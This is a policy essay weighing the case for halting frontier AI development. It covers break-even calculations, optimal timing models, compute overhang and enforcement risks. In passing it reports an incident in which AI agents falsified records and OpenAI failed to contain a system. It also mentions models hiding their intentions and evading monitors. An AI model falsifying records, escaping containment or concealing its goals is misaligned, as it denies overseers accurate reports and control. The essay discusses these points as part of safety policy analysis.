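Even a halt that every country obeyed would delay whatever good the next models might have done. In an essay on restraining AI development, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, says an ideal halt would probably be worth several years of delay. By ideal he means that everyone complies, governments start and end the halt for good reasons, and the delay is its only side effect. He is much less sure that an actual attempt by existing governments would do more good than harm.

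### The benefits a halt would delay

More capable AI might find cures that existing models can't. If it would prevent B deaths a year, the halt lasts T years and N people are alive, the halt saves more lives than it costs when it lowers the chance that everyone dies by more than

B × T / N

The numbers that follow are illustrative, because nobody knows B. If advanced AI would prevent 6 million deaths a year, about a tenth of the world's total, a ten-year halt costs 60 million lives. That is 0.75% of 8 billion people, so the halt breaks even if it cuts the chance of extinction by 0.75 percentage points, for example from 5% to 4.25%. Other assumptions give these break-even points:

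| Deaths AI would prevent each year | 1-year halt | 5-year halt | 10-year halt | 20-year halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.01 points | 0.06 points | 0.13 points | 0.25 points |
| 6 million | 0.08 points | 0.38 points | 0.75 points | 1.5 points |
| 30 million | 0.38 points | 1.9 points | 3.8 points | 7.5 points |
| 60 million (nearly all deaths) | 0.75 points | 3.8 points | 7.5 points | 15 points |

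The total loss from a halt stays the same even if new medicines take years to reach patients, because the halt delays the whole process by T years. The loss is smaller if researchers would have found those medicines without better AI. People would also keep using today's models during a halt, so B should include only the deaths that those models can't help prevent.

A halt can reach the break-even point only if the danger is large enough to begin with. The superforecasters' median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, so on their figures a ten-year halt would cause more deaths than it prevented, even if it removed the danger completely. If the risk were 5%, the halt would have to remove 15% of it to break even.

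Extinction is much worse if future generations count. If it would also prevent the births of 100 billion people over the next thousand years, the cut in AI extinction risk at which a ten-year halt breaks even falls from 0.75 to 0.06 percentage points. But anyone who takes this longer view must also count the other ways civilisation could end during the delay. Carlsmith puts the risk from causes such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics at roughly 0.1% a year. If a safe superintelligence would remove that risk, a ten-year halt has to reduce the risk from AI by about one percentage point just to leave civilisation's chances of survival unchanged.

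To assess how a halt would affect people alive today, Carlsmith assumes that superintelligence would prevent all 60 million deaths each year, or 0.75% of the population. He concludes that continuing a halt is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year. He thinks that would be quite easy in the first few years, but perhaps not to sustain for decades.

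### How long to wait

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, generally recommends shorter delays. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease rather than to Russian roulette. He considers only the interests of people alive today and assumes that they have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence they would have 1,400, the average if everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would increase life expectancy unless the chance of killing everyone exceeded 97% (1 − 40/1,400).

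He then lets safety improve with time. The chance of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r, while people die at a yearly rate of m₀ before a successful launch and m₁ after it. Life expectancy is highest if the launch comes after

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

years, or immediately if the result is negative. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the formula gives a wait of eight months. Developers would then launch with an 18.6% chance of killing everyone, because by that point another year of waiting would cost existing people more than it gained them. The longest waits come from a high starting risk and fairly slow progress. If safety improves quickly, the work is soon done, and if it barely improves, waiting achieves little.

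Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year (1/40) strongly affects this result. It implies that 22% of the people alive today would die within ten years, while Carlsmith's 0.75% implies about 7%. Carlsmith suspects that Bostrom's figure is too high, and for a short delay he is probably right, because the result depends on how many people die during the delay, and most people alive today will die after it ends.

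Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) instead weighs the danger from AI against other threats to humanity as a whole. In that model, the best time to launch comes when another year of safety work would improve the odds of survival by no more than the other threats reduce them. The table applies the two models to a starting risk of 20%:

| Whose survival counts | Yearly danger while waiting | Wait if AI risk falls 10% a year | Wait if AI risk halves each year |
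|---|---|---|---|
| Existing people, with Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| Existing people, with Carlsmith's death rate | 0.75% | 11 years | 4.4 years |
| Humanity as a whole, with Carlsmith's estimate of other threats | 0.1% | 29 years | 7 years |

Whether the best wait is months or decades can therefore depend on the moral question of whose survival counts. All these figures assume that safety keeps improving at the same rate, which is doubtful over 29 years. Binder found that humanity could rationally accept risks of a few percent under some assumptions, and that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept more.

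In a more detailed model, Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of becoming superintelligent, because they can then study that system directly. He advises reaching that capability quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). This is an argument against halting now, but it assumes that developers can keep the system contained while they study it, which OpenAI failed to do in the Hugging Face case.

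Others say that governments should pause later, because the public will tolerate only one short pause or because today's models aren't dangerous enough to justify one. *AI pause the case for ASAP* calls these arguments questionable. Waiting for the best moment is risky if nobody can tell in advance when it will be.

Bostrom doesn't offer *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a complete case for speed. In the online discussion of the paper, he says he would not endorse considering only existing people as his overall moral view. He had also planned to analyse the timing that would best protect humanity's long-term survival, but he writes in the introduction that this work "might never get done". Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, nonetheless reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

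### Whether standing still is safe

A halt also prolongs the world's exposure to dangers that already exist. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, consider a world whose yearly risk of catastrophe, δ, depends on its level of technology, A. If technology advances at speed v, the total risk over all future levels is

∫ (δ(A) / v) dA

Faster progress means less time at each dangerous level. If a dangerous stage carries a 0.5% risk of catastrophe each year and lasts 20 years, the total risk is 9.5%. Passing through the stage twice as fast lowers that to 4.9%, while stopping for ten years in the middle raises it to about 14%.

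Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that richer societies can afford to give up more consumption for safety. Risk may therefore rise and then fall as people become wealthier, a pattern they call an existential risk Kuznets curve. They write in the abstract of the latest version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) that the risk-minimising rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may be high.

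This is a good objection to stopping all technological progress, but a much weaker one to halting frontier AI. The result is about speeding up every technology together, and the two economists accept that advancing vaccines while discouraging the engineering of pathogens may be better than speeding up or slowing down all research. They also treat the risk of developing a technology, which they call transition risk, separately from the risk of living with it. If building superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever people do it, postponing it doesn't change the total risk from building it.

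But 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes a passage from the newer version in which faster growth increases transition risk if the yearly danger rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments. For example, if doubling the pace makes each year four times as dangerous, developers finish in half the time but face twice the total risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out a further assumption, that humans remain in charge and spend more on safety as they notice the danger. An AI with fixed values of its own might not increase that spending.

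### Whether safety research needs stronger models

A halt is less useful if it also stops the research that would make AI safe. Nora Belrose made this objection in *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay from a 2023 debate about pausing AI. She argued that researchers improve alignment by trying a method, seeing how the model behaves and correcting it. A pause would have confined them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align fairly well. She also argued that before 2020, researchers had no general-purpose model to study and produced theories that did little to help with later systems.

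That objection has weakened, because today's models fail in much more serious ways than earlier ones did. Amodei thinks they offer almost endless material for research, and the Hugging Face attack is one example. During a halt, researchers could study why agents falsified records, which monitors would have caught them, and whether training can remove the behaviour without teaching a model to hide it.

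Still, new generations of models can fail in new ways, and Pachocki expects current auditing methods to get worse at finding these failures. A method that worked on every existing model might fail on the next one, and during a halt nobody could find out. Researchers could partly test for this by developing a method on an older model and trying it on a newer existing one. It would be encouraging if methods designed for GPT-4 worked on Astra without changes, but that test couldn't reveal failures that appear only in models after Astra.

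The early years of a halt would probably be the most productive. Bostrom expects a burst of progress lasting weeks or months once researchers gain access to a highly capable system, then about a year of fast progress, several years of moderate progress and very slow progress after that. If research on today's models follows a similar pattern, an extra year or two is much easier to justify than the 20 years ControlAI proposes.

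The effects of a halt also depend on what it forbids. Belrose argues that alignment research and capabilities research are almost inseparable. Training on human feedback, for instance, made language models both better behaved and more useful. A research ban as broad as MIRI's could therefore forbid some of the alignment research that the halt is meant to allow time for. Carlsmith hopes that AI will do much of the safety research, because human specialists are scarce and slow. He would therefore want a halt to leave enough computing power for that work.

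Yudkowsky and Soares propose using a halt to make people more intelligent, so they can solve alignment themselves. Carlsmith expects biological enhancement to take more than a decade, since scientists would have to develop it, create the enhanced people and wait for them to do the research.

### Stored-up progress

If chips and algorithms keep improving during a halt, developers could train a much stronger model as soon as it ends. Belrose calculated that if chips' performance per dollar kept doubling every 2.5 years, the same money would buy 16 times as much computing after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. Normally, developers can learn from each model's failures before building a slightly stronger one. A large jump would skip the models in between, and Belrose thinks almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from such jumps.

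The jump would compress years of progress into one step, though it wouldn't take AI further than it would have gone without a halt. Its size depends on what the halt restricts. Under the table's assumptions, without restrictions, the computing power available for training doubles every year and training efficiency triples. With a ban on research, the assumed yearly gain in efficiency falls to 1.5-fold.

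| What a five-year halt restricts | Computing power at the end | Training efficiency at the end | Combined jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training only | 32 times | 243 times | 7,776 times |
| Training and research | 32 times | 7.6 times | 243 times |
| Training, research and production of training chips | Unchanged | 7.6 times | 7.6 times |
| The same, with nine-tenths of existing training chips retired | One-tenth | 7.6 times | 0.76 times |

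The figure in the top row is probably too high, because companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for training, and researchers couldn't test their ideas in large runs. Still, in this example, a cap on chip production makes the jump 32 times smaller. If factories also replaced old training chips with inference-only ones, developers would restart with less effective computing power than they had before. A cap on all chips would also slow the improvement of existing models, which often give better answers when they have enough computing power to try several solutions and check them.

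Belrose's objection therefore applies mainly to proposals that don't restrict chips, which included most proposals when she wrote. Governments could also raise the training limit gradually, as Finke recommends. Belrose replies that the computing power developers may legally use would still grow faster than it would have without a pause. That is true if governments want to use up the stored progress. If they raise the limit only as fast as chips and algorithms improve, they avoid a jump, but the stored progress never shrinks and some limit has to remain.

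### Enforcement and tyranny

Belrose's wider objection has two parts, and she considers either one sufficient. She argues that governments probably can't establish a global pause that achieves its aims. If they could, she argues, the institutions enforcing it would make permanent worldwide tyranny unacceptably likely, which she also counts as an existential catastrophe.

For the first part, she predicts that some countries would stay out, laboratories would secretly rent computers there, and the least cautious researchers would work for them. A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* calls this a straw man, because advocates want the pause as a stopgap until there is stronger international regulation. The comment corrects the account of what advocates want, but gives no reason to think such regulation is more likely.

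The two parts are strongest together, because governments need more surveillance to stop more of the leaks. How oppressive that surveillance becomes depends on what governments watch. Inspecting chip factories and data centres affects relatively few people, but making sure that nobody anywhere is secretly improving algorithms would require a surveillance system that Carlsmith finds much scarier.

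He calculates that at the recent rate of algorithmic progress, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. So controls on chips alone might be enough for a few years. The tyranny objection is much stronger against a halt lasting decades, because governments would then have to police research as well.

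Approving new models could also concentrate power. A national regulator can judge a company's model without owning it, as America's aviation authority certifies aircraft without building them. Carlsmith sees no equally neutral judge between rival countries, since each would expect inspectors to pass its secrets to the other. Governments could solve this by sharing everything or merging their projects, but whoever ran the merged project would control the most powerful AI in the world. Uncontrolled competition may also concentrate power, so the risk of tyranny has to be weighed on both sides.

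### A pause that never ends

In the same 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett estimated a 10 to 50% chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, with no predictable end date. He thought legislators could do this by banning it openly, extending a temporary pause or setting standards that nobody could meet. Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium of 2011, for example, became part of a plan to close all its reactors. In the United States, building a nuclear plant remained legal, but capacity has hardly grown since 1990. A rule requiring developers to prove a model safe could hold back AI in the same way, because nobody knows how to prove that a model isn't hiding its intentions.

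Barnett thinks a long halt would probably require something close to a global police state. He estimates that training human-level AI might eventually take only about 10²⁴ FLOP, which is the upper limit in MIRI's draft agreement. As chips became cheaper, more people could afford such a run. He is uncertain about a brief pause, and would prefer a police state to an AI catastrophe if the catastrophe were clearly imminent. In 2023 he saw little evidence of that danger in the behaviour of real systems. The Hugging Face attack is some evidence of danger, but it doesn't show that a catastrophe is imminent.

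The economist Robin Hanson made a similar criticism in September 2026, writing that past efforts to pause big changes have typically "just blocked change indefinitely". Barnett's examples suggest a more mixed record. Bans on human cloning and on nuclear tests in the atmosphere have lasted, but scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, and the 2014 moratorium on research that makes viruses more dangerous also ended. Scientists had a clear way to end the DNA moratorium, which was to agree on laboratory precautions. Nobody has yet written an equally practical condition for ending a halt to frontier AI development.

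Hanson also doubts that people are close to large improvements in their ability to control AI. If he is right, they would gain little by waiting. One of his readers replied that companies in a hurry make careless mistakes, and that more time would help them apply what they already know. OpenAI's response to the warnings before the Hugging Face attack supports this reply, although pacing or stricter national rules could also reduce carelessness. Hanson thinks AI is unlikely to kill everyone soon, and he would see great value in a successful AI civilisation even if it contained no humans. Someone who cares mainly about human survival has much more reason than he does to accept the risk of an overlong halt.

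A fixed end date would help, but governments could keep extending it. Bostrom explains that each time the date arrived, waiting a little longer might look sensible, especially if the people in charge were young and healthy enough to wait. Even so, a later government could end a halt that had gone on too long, while extinction is permanent. This difference is much less reassuring if the halt has produced a tyranny that no later government can replace.

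### A good halt and a good attempt

Someone convinced that an ideal halt would be good might still reasonably oppose a particular attempt. Bostrom warns that governments might exempt national security work, which would push AI development into military laboratories with less public oversight. A pause that came too early could seem pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it mattered. Carlsmith worries most about concentrated power and about democracies losing ground to authoritarian states.

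To see how much the chance of failure matters, imagine a ten-year halt that would lower the risk of extinction by 5 points if it held. With the earlier assumption of 6 million preventable deaths a year, it has to lower the risk by 0.75 points on average. The required chance of success depends on how much harm a failed attempt would do:

| Effect of a failed attempt on the risk of extinction | Chance of success needed |
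|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| Raises it by 2 points | 39% |
| Raises it by 5 points | 58% |

These figures are invented, and they include all ten years of delay for a failed attempt, even though it might collapse much sooner. They show that two people can agree completely about the value of a successful halt and still disagree about whether to try one with a 30% chance of success.

Some kinds of halt have less potential to do harm than others. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its lead on safety work, because this requires no new enforcement body and ends when a competitor catches up. He suggests that if the United States and China were level, they could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle. A permanent worldwide ban could gain far more time, but it would give its enforcers more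 power and be harder to end.

Carlsmith would rather have limits that apply at every stage of development, with a way to approve the next stage, than a single pause after which the race resumes. He supports starting now to prepare the means to restrain AI, so that governments can use them if the evidence becomes more worrying. But he opposes giving up technical safety research to campaign only for a halt, because that research could help whether or not governments agree to one.
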